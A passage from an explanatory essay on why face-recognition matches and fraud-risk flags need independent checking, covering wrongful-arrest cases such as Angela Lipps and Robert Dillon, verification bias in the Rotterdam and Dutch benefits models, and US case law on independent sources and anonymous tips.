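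Police files don't always record search results that count against a lead. Robert Williams was missing from NEC's candidate list, and Press's *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* reports that a third search, of an FBI database, returned nobody at all. Both results became known only because Williams sued. The FBI result is weaker evidence about Williams than about the picture, which his lawyer suspects was too poor to search with.

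Recording checks that found nothing doesn't help with checks that nobody made. An investigator who stops early may never make the check that would have cleared the suspect.

### Angela Lipps's bank records

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on the card through a face search, which led to a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures. Because the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it, even a correct match would not have established that Lipps was the woman at the counter.

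US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. According to her complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she had never been to North Dakota and differed from the woman on the video in build, facial features and tattoos. Her court-appointed lawyer, Jay Greenwood, told radio station KFGO that police had looked at Facebook to see whether she resembled the woman, "and then it kind of ended at that".

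Greenwood obtained her bank records, which showed that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud. Reviewing them took five minutes, according to PPC Land. But he did not tell prosecutors that he had new evidence until 12 December, five months after the arrest.

News reports put her time in jail at between "more than five months" and six months. Counting from the dates, she was held for 163 days. She spent 108 of them in Tennessee, a figure that TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) also reports, and 55 in North Dakota before her release on Christmas Eve, or on 23 December according to the police timeline. The face match didn't cause all of the delay, because Tennessee first had to resolve alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

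In March 2026 Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, defended the investigation. He told KFGO that his detectives had taken other steps besides using AI, and that both the state's attorney and a judge had found probable cause. A week later he admitted errors and banned his officers from using face searches run by other police departments. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the case was still open. The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors had dismissed the charges without prejudice, which means they can bring them again.

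Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and didn't match the woman on the video, and that he didn't disclose that the match came from the fake card. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

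Zibolski's first defence has a weakness whoever wins. The state's attorney and the judge were reviewing a file that the detective had put together. They could notice a bad argument in it, but they would have needed unusual curiosity to notice that nobody had requested a bank statement. Three people's approval is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, for the same reason that the four fingerprint examiners' agreement was in the Mayfield case.

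West Fargo's detectives had the same lead and were investigating a similar fraud. They decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anybody.

Police in Maryland allegedly made the same omission in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whose 2021 arrest became public only in 2026. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, write that her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma, and that detectives never checked whether she could have been in Maryland when someone was defrauding banks there. The thief had also used a cheque made out to a name with no connection to the accounts, which nobody looked into. A bank investigator told police in one county that face-recognition software had identified Williams. He told police in the next two counties only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, so they didn't know that the lead came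 from AI.

### The regular customer

The restaurant manager who picked Robert Dillon's photograph had earlier told the investigating officer that the suspect was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, so he was very unlikely to be a regular. According to the ACLU, the warrant application included her identification of Dillon but left out her earlier statement.

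The application also left out the plate-reader result and a phone call the officer made to Dillon on the day he received the match. Dillon told the officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, the officer answered that he was convinced it was Dillon. The ACLU alleges that the investigation file contains no record of the call.

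A suspect's denial is weak evidence, since guilty people deny things too. The scar was more useful, because the officer could have checked the video for it.

If the culprit was a regular, the restaurant probably had more information about him, such as older recordings that might have shown his face more clearly. He also collected a meal on the night without ordering at the counter, so he may have ordered through the restaurant's app, which would link the order to a phone number, an email address or a payment card. The ACLU believes that the officer requested none of these records. They could have helped identify the man whoever he was, whereas every check the officer made after the face match tested only whether he was Dillon.

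The manager's remark could also have made the plate check much stronger, because a regular would have made many trips. The officer asked for three days of data. Suppose, as a guess, that a visitor would have come in one of his own vehicles 80% of the time, and that a plate reader would have caught it on 60% of those trips. A guilty man would then escape notice on 52% of visits, so finding nothing lowers a 20% chance of guilt only to about 12%. If the officer had asked for a period that covered five trips and still found nothing, the chance would have dropped below 1%.

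The officer received the plate result on 12 January 2024, two days after the manager chose Dillon. The file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July, when the officer applied for the warrant. Nobody showed a photograph to the girl the man had approached.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The charges against Dillon ended within weeks of his arrest, and the record of the arrest has since been wiped. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office told ABC News that they couldn't comment. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's face-search system, said in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that its training makes clear that search results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. It argued that any blame lies with the officer who decided that a search result alone justified an arrest. Dillon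 originally sued the Pinellas office too, but his amended complaint of July 2026 no longer names it.

### Evidence that police already had

Sometimes a check on the lead is already under way, so police don't need to think of a new one. In February 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery after a face search. An officer had compared the pictures and agreed with the software. Parks spent ten days in jail. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man, according to documents from Parks's lawsuit that The Washington Post reviewed. Yu and Wessler write that police hadn't waited for the laboratory's results.

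Waiting would have delayed the police somewhat, but it would have given them evidence unrelated to anyone's appearance. Woodbridge paid Parks $300,000 to settle his suit without admitting wrongdoing, and its police didn't answer the Post's questions. The reporters found no sign that anyone had charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched.

According to Yu and Wessler, in April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. A face search doesn't use height or weight, so a look-alike it finds may be any size. People easily misjudge height by an inch or two, but an eight-inch difference is hard to explain that way. An officer could have compared Williams's size with the wanted man's as soon as Williams was in the room.

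Police looked for evidence against the lead in Alonzo Sawyer's case and found it. A man beat a bus driver near Baltimore on the morning of 26 March 2022. An analyst's facial recognition search led to Sawyer, and his probation officer identified him from the video. Police arrested him on 31 March and visited the house where he had been staying.

Press reports that Sawyer's sister-in-law told investigators he had been asleep on her couch at 7:45 that morning and was still there at about 9:30, well after the attack. They found no clothes like the attacker's. The next day they showed the driver six photographs. She ticked "no" beside Sawyer's and added that he was "Not the person who assaulted me."

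A relative may lie to protect a suspect, and a guilty man can throw his clothes away. The driver's answer was harder to dismiss. She had seen her attacker up close and had no reason to protect Sawyer, and witnesses tend to pick look-alikes by mistake. The probation officer had met Sawyer only twice, according to Sawyer, who wore a face mask both times. The probation officer had also told police at first that he wasn't certain.

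Three of the four checks counted against the lead, but police relied on the one that supported it. Sawyer stayed in jail, and nobody told him what the driver had said. Police released him a few days after the probation officer withdrew his identification. The state's attorney for Baltimore County later told the Post that Sawyer was "wronged" and that police should never have arrested him.

### What the counts leave out

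The Post's review of police files, published in January 2025, is the broadest study of how often officers don't look for evidence beyond the match. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use face searches. Forty shared records of cases in which a search had led to an arrest, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether anyone had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence.

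Fifteen departments, nearly two-thirds of those with usable records, made at least one arrest on a match alone. Among all 40 departments that shared records, the share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. Another 35 departments shared nothing. These figures don't show how common such arrests were, because one was enough to include a department, and some of the people arrested were presumably guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor told the Post that officers should be free to use common sense. Some other departments denied that they arrest people on a match alone, but didn't provide documents to support this.

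The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States. The ACLU counted 14 in the spring of 2026 and 15 by June, when it published *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The two organizations counted slightly different things. The Post included Jason Vernau, whom the software had correctly identified from a video of the wrong customer. The ACLU's list leaves him out because it covers only mistaken matches. The list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case, although prosecutors dropped the charges against him after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

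New cases also take a long time to become public. For 12 of the 15 people, the ACLU gives the month of the arrest and the month it became public. The gap ranged from two months to almost five years, and was more than nine months in half of the cases. The number of known wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably grow.

The share of arrests after a face match that are wrongful is unknown, because nobody publishes how many people police arrest after a match. Defenders of the technology point out that only a handful of the millions of searches police have run are known to have ended in a wrongful arrest. But most searches don't lead to an arrest, so they gave police no opportunity to arrest the wrong person.

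The number of known mistakes isn't a reliable measure either, because people who never learn about a face search can't report it as the cause of their arrest. When the Post published its review, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose a search. The warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man accused of thefts in Louisiana, didn't mention one, and he found out because his lawyer overheard an officer call him a "positive match". An innocent person who pleads guilty will also usually be counted as a success.

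Suppose that police have made 10,000 arrests after face matches. If the 15 known mistakes are the only ones, the error rate is 0.15%. If only one wrongful arrest in 20 becomes public, there have been 300, and the rate is 3%. We can't tell from either count which rate is right. The lists of known cases can't support critics who claim a high error rate or defenders who claim a low one, because a lead that ends in the conviction of the right person doesn't lead to a lawsuit and so isn't listed.

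The cases are more useful for showing which checks would have caught a mistake. The Post concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people before arresting them by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up on the physical evidence.

### Checks that could have gone either way

The face match was the only reason anyone looked at Lipps's bank records, but the records were still excellent evidence because they could have shown that she made purchases in Fargo.

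A check that can clear an innocent person also strengthens the case against a guilty one when it fails to clear him. Suppose card payments and phone records would put 80% of innocent suspects somewhere else at the time of the crime, but only 2% of guilty ones, who might have lent somebody a card. If a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty, records that put him elsewhere lower it to less than 1%, and records that don't raise it to 55%. Even a detective who is sure he has the right man therefore has a good reason to run the check.

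Press recounts how, in 2019, an agent investigating the sexual abuse of a child had a photograph of a suspect but no name. A colleague ran it through Clearview AI, which returned an Instagram picture of two bodybuilders at a trade show. A man behind a table in the background looked like the suspect. The agent called the company that had the table, which led to Andres Rafael Viola. Prosecutors had other evidence, including images from Viola's electronic devices, so they didn't have to rely on the resemblance. Viola was convicted and sentenced to 35 years in prison.

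An innocent look-alike could have been standing behind that table, but investigators would have been very unlikely to find such images on his devices. Similarly, federal investigators used phone locations and social media posts as well as face searches in the cases that followed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A phone's location could have shown that a person the software picked out was nowhere near the building.

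In the cases of Lipps, Osorio and Sawyer, the suspect's side found the decisive evidence or got police to act on it. That is much harder for somebody who has no lawyer yet, pays in cash or hears about the accusation too late. Police came to Christopher Gatlin eight months after the attack on the security guard. He thought he had been at home with his family that day but had nothing to prove it.

The delay makes a missing alibi weaker evidence of guilt. In the example above, 80% of innocent people could show they were elsewhere, so failing to do so raised the chance of guilt from 20% to 55%. If only 20% of innocent people can still do so after eight months, the same failure raises the chance only to 23%.

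## Whether checking flagged files can confirm the system that flagged them

A tax office or benefits agency may check thousands of files that its software has flagged, and managers then use the results to judge the software. A flag is informative only if flagged files are faulty more often than unflagged ones. Checking only flagged files can't establish this, even if auditors find faults in many of them, so someone also has to check some unflagged files.

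### Checking only the positives

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood, and recommend a biopsy only to men whose level is above a threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information about how many men with lower levels have cancer.

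A study that counts only the men who had a biopsy will overstate the share of cancers the test detects, because the cancers the test missed are absent from the data. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, such a study will also understate the share of healthy people who test negative, because most of them are absent too. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this mistake, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

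Suppose a system flags 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 files, and auditors find faults in 200 of the flagged files. To judge the system, the agency needs to compare that result with the fault rate in unflagged files. If auditors check a random sample of 1,000 unflagged files and find faults in 190, the system has done hardly better than random selection. If they find faults in only ten, the system has done well.

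| | 190 of 1,000 unflagged files are faulty | 10 of 1,000 unflagged files are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in flagged files | 200 | 200 |
| Estimated faults in the 99,000 unflagged files | 18,810 | 990 |
| Share of all faults that the system flagged | 1% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.07 | 21 |

Until auditors open some unflagged files, the agency can't tell which column describes its situation. Even the system's small advantage in the first column may be luck, because with samples of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 percentage points in favour of random selection to 4.5 points in favour of the system.

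In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for verification bias that works much like the table. It takes the disease rate among the few people who tested negative but were fully examined anyway, and applies it to everyone else who tested negative. This is reasonable only if the people examined resemble those who weren't. Agencies often open an unflagged file because of a tip or a complaint, so those files are unusual. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's report on its welfare fraud model, 50% to 60% of past investigations had found a problem, compared with 10% to 25% in random samples.

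The correction is also unreliable when the system misses very few faults. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged files contains one faulty file, the agency will estimate that the system caught 67% of all faults. If it contains three, the estimate falls to 40%.

### When findings train the next version

Many systems learn from the results of earlier checks, so one version's blind spots can carry over into the next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains how this happens with software that decides where to send police patrols.

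They imagine one officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other neighbourhood add no balls, because he isn't there to see them.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer will never learn this from the urn, because the long-run mix of colours depends on the balls it started with and on early luck. If he encounters a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, he will eventually spend almost all his time in the second, although it has only 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation using estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. A fair division would have sent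 57% of patrols to the busier district, but in the simulation its share moved towards 100%.

Residents' crime reports help correct the error because they come in from both districts wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to 57%. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area.

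One remedy is to discount discoveries from places the police visit often. To apply this to an audit, suppose that 10% of files are faulty in each of two groups, and that auditors check 90 files from the first group and ten from the second. On average, they will find nine faults in the first group and one in the second. If they drop 90% of the findings from the first group and 10% from the second, an average of 0.9 findings will remain for each, which correctly shows no difference between the groups.

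An audit office can take the simpler step of recording correct files as well as faulty ones. It can then compare fault rates instead of counts, so nine faults in 90 files and one in ten both come out at 10%. The officer keeps sending a larger share of patrols to one area because he counts crimes but not visits. Recording the total number of checks prevents that, but auditors still learn nothing new about groups they don't check. If an early version of the system wrongly treats some group as safe, the mistake can last for years.

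### Rotterdam's comparison group

Rotterdam built its model to choose which of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The first attempts failed because the project team had extracted its data after the investigations the model was learning from, so the data included what investigators had found. One version learned that people who lived outside Rotterdam, for example in Breda or Suriname, often received benefits unlawfully. But only residents can get the benefit, so their files had almost certainly said "Rotterdam" until investigators entered the true address. The lead therefore depended on evidence from the follow-up. The team fixed this by reconstructing each file as it stood just before the investigation.

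When the team tried one of the improved models on past investigations, it was correct for 90% of the 500 people with the highest scores. In 2017 the city tested a newer version on people it had not yet selected for investigation. Investigators received a mixed list of people with very high scores and people chosen at random, without knowing who was who.

| | High scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
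| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Average amount reclaimed | €2,576 | €3,187 |

The 40% has to be compared with the rate in the random group. The overall difference of about ten percentage points could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the city would have needed about 380 people in each group. The difference in terminated benefits is larger and very unlikely to be chance, so the model was probably better than random choice at finding benefits to terminate, but it was no better at finding money to reclaim.

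Putting both groups through the same investigation at the same time also mattered. An earlier random sample had found problems in 24% of cases, and a later one, in part of the city, had found them in 16% of roughly the first 1,000 cases. If Gemeente Rotterdam had compared the model with either sample, the model would have looked considerably better than it did in the pilot.

Beating random choice is a low standard, though. The city had previously selected people by simple facts about their living arrangements. When it investigated 2,401 men who lived in someone else's household, it ended benefits for 23.5% of them, about the same share as when it used the model. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that nobody had evaluated whether the city's algorithms outperformed older methods.

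The pilot also found signs of a feedback loop. Everyone in the high-scoring group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, if only because of a tip, compared with 31% of the random group. The project team warned that the model might keep returning the same people and keep missing groups that had escaped attention. People who had more letters, calls and appointments with the city also got higher scores, and the team asked whether they were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to get caught. The fraud records may also have weakened the blinding, since an investigator who saw a long history of suspicion could guess why the person was on the list.

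Braun, Constantaras and colleagues later obtained the model and its training data, which they analysed in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Age was the model's most important variable, but the data contained only 52 people under 27, while they estimated that a representative dataset would have contained about 880. They also explain that the model could be misled because the data mixed people the city had chosen at random with others chosen because of tips or campaigns against particular groups. If tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and women are more often the subject of tips, the model will associate women with fraud even if they commit no more of it than men.

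Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city told Braun and colleagues that it had changed the variables four times and that no such model could be completely free of bias.

### Unanswered letters in the Dutch benefits affair

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch benefits agency used a model to select which applications for rent and childcare benefit staff would check by hand. In the childcare benefits affair, the agency wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of parents. The model was one of several ways the agency chose whom to check.

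The model had a high hit rate. It selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them, according to the agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Staff didn't know an application's score or why they were checking it, the Dutch finance ministry told parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). But the ministry also admitted that the agency had wrongly corrected benefits when people didn't send in documents or when staff failed to record them properly.

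The agency's study included a sample of 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and for which staff had then stopped the benefit. Staff had written to 92 of these applicants for information, and 88 didn't reply or replied incompletely. Only six of the 88 got a reminder, although the law required one before the agency could stop a benefit. Thirty of the 100 applicants objected or asked for a review, and 21 of them succeeded.

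An unanswered letter is weak evidence that someone isn't entitled to a benefit, and it may be misleading about the same people the model gets wrong. The applications with the highest scores came disproportionately from single parents on low incomes who did not have Dutch nationality. Someone who reads little Dutch or is already struggling may be more likely to leave an official letter unanswered, even if their application was correct. Blinding the staff couldn't prevent this, because the shared errors would come from the applicants' circumstances rather than from what the staff knew.

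The results then became training examples for later versions. If staff recorded an unanswered letter as an incorrect application, the model may have learned to recognise people who don't answer letters. Its hit rate would have risen as it got better at recognising them.

Feedback from the checks sometimes lowered a factor's weight instead of raising it. At first the model raised the score of anyone without Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority later judged unlawful and discriminatory. According to the ministry, this factor lost weight over the years as staff found more correct applications from such people, and the agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Unlike the officer with the urn, the agency recorded its checks of correct applications and also checked some applications at random.

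The 2024 study compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. But the agency had also considered the comparison cases high-risk. The comparison can therefore show whether staff were unusually strict with people the model flagged, but not whether the model flagged the right people, which the agency explicitly declined to judge.

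Other investigations also used the scores. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) describes how a screening team added them to reports of possible organised fraud. A reader could have treated a tip and a high score as separate reasons for suspicion, even if both came from the same facts about the applicant. The benefits agency also chose 107 addresses for joint inspections with other agencies partly because of the scores, and benefits changed at only 11 of them.

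### A low hit rate in Britain

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions introduced a system that picks out housing benefit claims for review. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the department justified this with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk claims were for the wrong amount. The Guardian reported that official figures the campaign group later obtained showed that two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate, more than 200,000 people had been reviewed unnecessarily, and about £4.4 million had been spent on checks that saved nothing.

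The fall may mean that the pilot claims were unusual, or that staff examined them more thoroughly. Either way, the pilot, like Rotterdam's tests on past cases, was a poor guide to what happened in practice.

However, these figures don't show that the system was useless. If a third of flagged claims are wrong, the system is finding errors well if only 5% of the others are wrong, but is no better than chance if a third of the others are wrong too. Critics who cite a low hit rate and officials who cite a high one both need to compare flagged claims with unflagged ones. The harm to the 200,000 people is a separate objection, which would stand even if the system were much better than chance.

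### What a faulty file proves

If the original invoice and the bank statement show that a company paid the same bill twice, that finding holds whether the auditor chose the bill because of software, on a hunch or at random. In the earlier example, the 200 faults are real in both columns of the table. The Dutch case adds the condition that the records must establish the fault itself, not merely that somebody failed to disprove it.

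Targeting also saves work when it succeeds. At the rates in Rotterdam's pilot, 100 investigations of people with high scores would end about 23 benefits, compared with about nine for 100 random investigations. The project team estimated that using the highest scores to choose 3,000 investigations a year would save the city about €2 million. It also argued that better targeting would spare people who followed the rules from being investigated.

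An office that only wants to correct as many files as possible with its current staff can reasonably rely on these arguments if it has compared its system with the alternatives. But the 200 faults are evidence only about the 200 files in which they were found. If the agency assumed that the flagged files were typical, it would estimate that 20,000 of its 100,000 files were faulty. The real number in the second column of the table is about 1,200.

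ISA 500, the current international standard on audit evidence, allows auditors of company accounts to pick out specific items because they are large or suspicious. But under its guidance, auditors can't project the results onto the remaining items, because this kind of selection provides no evidence about them. To draw conclusions about those items, auditors have to test everything or take a proper sample. The standard doesn't bind benefits agencies, but the same reasoning applies to them.

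The standard took effect in 2009, before today's AI tools, and the board that writes it, the IAASB, is now revising it. In August 2026 it published drafts of a new ISA 500 and two related standards for consultation. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) include a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment" and put more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure. That emphasis could help here, since finding faulty files and estimating how many there are require different procedures. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for final versions.

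ISCA's *International News* (2026), from Singapore's accountancy institute, reported in November that the board had separately published the first of four guides on how audit firms should control the quality of AI tools. The fourth guide, on monitoring the tools after firms have started to use them, is due in July or August 2027, according to the IAASB. Monitoring is when a firm would discover whether its unflagged files contain as many faults as its flagged ones.

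### Making the comparison fair

Auditors can test the system by comparing flagged files with a random sample of unflagged ones, but only if they examine both groups equally thoroughly. Suppose 20% of files in each group are faulty. If auditors expect trouble in flagged files and find 90% of the faults there, but find only 60% in files they think are routine, they will report faults in 18% of flagged files and 12% of unflagged ones. Flagged files will then seem 50% more likely to be faulty, even though the system is useless. To avoid this bias, Rotterdam's investigators worked from a mixed list without knowing which files had been flagged.

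Flagged and unflagged files also have to be checked the same way. In a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes a screening method look more accurate than it is. An agency would make the same mistake if it visited the homes of people it had flagged but checked only the paperwork of everyone else.

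Random checks take time that auditors could spend on flagged files, but the loss can be small. An office that can check 1,000 files a year, with a system as good as the one in the second column of the table, would find about 19 fewer faults out of 200 if it used 100 of those checks on random unflagged files. It would probably find only one or two faults in the random sample, which is good evidence that the system works, because the sample would contain about 19 if the system were no better than chance. A small sample is enough to tell these two cases apart, but measuring a modest advantage like Rotterdam's takes a much larger one.

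The office can add the same random files to the training data, where they are the only regular source of information about groups that the system does not flag. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding random samples to welfare checks for this reason. The office has to weight each finding, as in Ensign and colleagues' remedy. If it samples one in 99 unflagged files, each fault it finds there counts as 99 faults.

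A harder objection is that random checks subject people to investigation without any reason to suspect them. Opening an invoice at random harms nobody, but according to Braun and colleagues, some of Rotterdam's investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits. To reduce the burden, an agency can start every case, flagged or not, with records it already holds, and contact the person only if those records show a discrepancy. The comparison stays fair as long as the agency uses the same rule in both groups to decide who gets a letter or a visit.

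## What courts and rules accept as independent evidence

A judge reviewing a warrant application sees one suspect and whatever the detective chose to write about him, while an audit office can test its software on a thousand files before deciding how far to trust a flag. Most of the legal rules on independent evidence come from disputes about break-ins and anonymous letters, and they apply only loosely to face matches.

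US courts make several separate decisions about evidence. Before police search a home or make a planned arrest, a judge usually decides whether they have probable cause. The Supreme Court has described this as a "fair probability" and has never put a number on it. Later, the defence may ask a judge to exclude evidence that it says police obtained unlawfully. At trial, the judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury decides whether the whole case proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the suspect turns out to be innocent and sues, another judge decides whether the officer is liable.

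Evidence can pass one of these tests and fail another. An anonymous letter can help police get a search warrant, although no jury could properly convict on it. In the Minnesota burglary case, the judge excluded the face search as unreliable but let the prosecution continue because a tip had named the same man.

### Evidence found after an unlawful search

The phrase "independent source" goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officers had arrested two members of the Silverthorne family, then gone to their company's office without authority and taken its papers. A court made the government return the papers, but prosecutors used what they had learned to demand them again. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could not use knowledge it had gained by breaking the law. He added that the facts did not become "sacred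 and inaccessible", and that the government could prove them like any others if it also learned them from an independent source.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Murray v. United States* (1988). In April 1983, federal agents watched two suspected drug dealers drive vehicles out of a warehouse in South Boston, and officers later found marijuana in both vehicles. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw burlap-wrapped bales, and left. They applied for a warrant without mentioning the break-in. About eight hours after the break-in, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales.

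By four votes to three, the court ruled that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was "genuinely independent" of the first. The second search would not be independent if the agents had asked for the warrant because of what they saw during the first, or if they had told the magistrate what they saw and this had affected his decision. The trial court had never explicitly found that the agents would have asked for a warrant anyway, so the case went back for a finding on that question.

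That answer depends on what the agents would have done without the break-in, which is hard to establish. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, wanted a fact the court could verify, such as a warrant request begun before the break-in. The majority thought judges could disbelieve officers whose assurances were implausible.

*Murray* is about independence of origin. The second search added no evidence that there was marijuana in the warehouse, because the agents found the same bales they had already seen. The court wanted to leave the police no better and no worse off than if they had obeyed the law. It had used the same reasoning in *Nix v. Williams* (1984), where police violated a suspect's right to a lawyer and obtained statements that led them to his victim's body. Prosecutors could use evidence about the body because a search party would have found it anyway.

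Even when evidence does come from an unlawful act, a court can admit it if the connection has become weak enough. Lawyers call this attenuation, and the standard case is *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's home without probable cause. What he told them led them to another man, who handed over heroin and said he had got it from Toy and Wong Sun. The agents then arrested Wong Sun, also unlawfully. He was released, and several days later he returned voluntarily and made a statement. The Supreme Court allowed the statement because its link with the arrest had "become so attenuated as to dissipate the taint".

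The court also held that prosecutors could not use the heroin against Toy but could use it against Wong Sun, because the agents had not violated Wong Sun's own rights in getting it. The rulings differed even though it was equally certain in both cases that the packet contained heroin.

These doctrines apply only when police have broken the law, and US courts have generally not treated it as unlawful for police to compare a surveillance picture with photographs they already hold. Even if a court found a face search unlawful, the *Murray* test would be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence that followed. The plate-reader check on Robert Dillon's vehicles was some of the best evidence in the file, but it would fail the test because the match prompted the officer to run it. A hit from a second search engine that police always run would pass, even if both engines had used the same blurred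 still.

### What an anonymous tip has to get right

An anonymous tip is a closer comparison. Police receive it lawfully but can't tell how reliable it is, so they need more evidence before they can search or arrest anyone.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in a Chicago suburb received an unsigned letter accusing a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of selling drugs they bought in Florida. According to the letter, Sue would drive the car down and leave it there, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the boot. An officer found that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents saw him arrive, go to a motel room registered in his wife's name, and set off north by car with a woman the next morning.

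The agents saw nothing illegal, but the Supreme Court held that police had probable cause to search the car and the house, because someone who knew the couple's travel plans in such detail probably also knew the reason for them. The letter wrongly said Sue would fly home, but the court did not require every detail to be right.

*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) had the opposite outcome. An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found J.L., a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt, at the stop. They had no other reason to suspect him, but they searched him and found a gun. The court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful because a tip has to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality". Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the description did not show that the caller knew about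 a gun.

Both decisions make sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose one in five letters like the one about the Gateses is true, and that a true letter gets the travel plans right 90% of the time. If only 2% of false letters would get them right, confirming the trip raises the chance that the letter is true from 20% to 92%. But a spiteful neighbour might have heard about an innocent holiday. If half of all false letters come from people who know the travel plans, confirming the trip raises the chance only to 31%. Confirming the plaid shirt was even weaker evidence, because a liar at the bus stop would have described it as accurately as an honest caller.

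The details attached to a face match are often like the shirt. The name, age and address come from the record for the photograph. An officer who confirms that the man exists, lives at that address and looks like the person in the video has confirmed things that would be true of any look-alike. The Gates letter was somewhat credible because it correctly gave details that an outsider would probably have got wrong. A face match isn't based on inside knowledge, and the accuracy of a licensing database is no reason to trust the match.

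J.L.'s case also involved a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest. Police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone and pat him down for a weapon, and details too weak to meet that standard can hardly amount to probable cause.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because J.L. was easy to find and the doubt was over whether he had committed a crime. In a face-match case, video often proves the crime, and the doubt is over who committed it. A prosecutor could therefore point out that the "assertion of illegality" is already proved. The better lesson from the two cases is that police should confirm whichever part of the lead is uncertain, using a fact that would probably be different if the lead were wrong.

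### Osorio v. Kilmer

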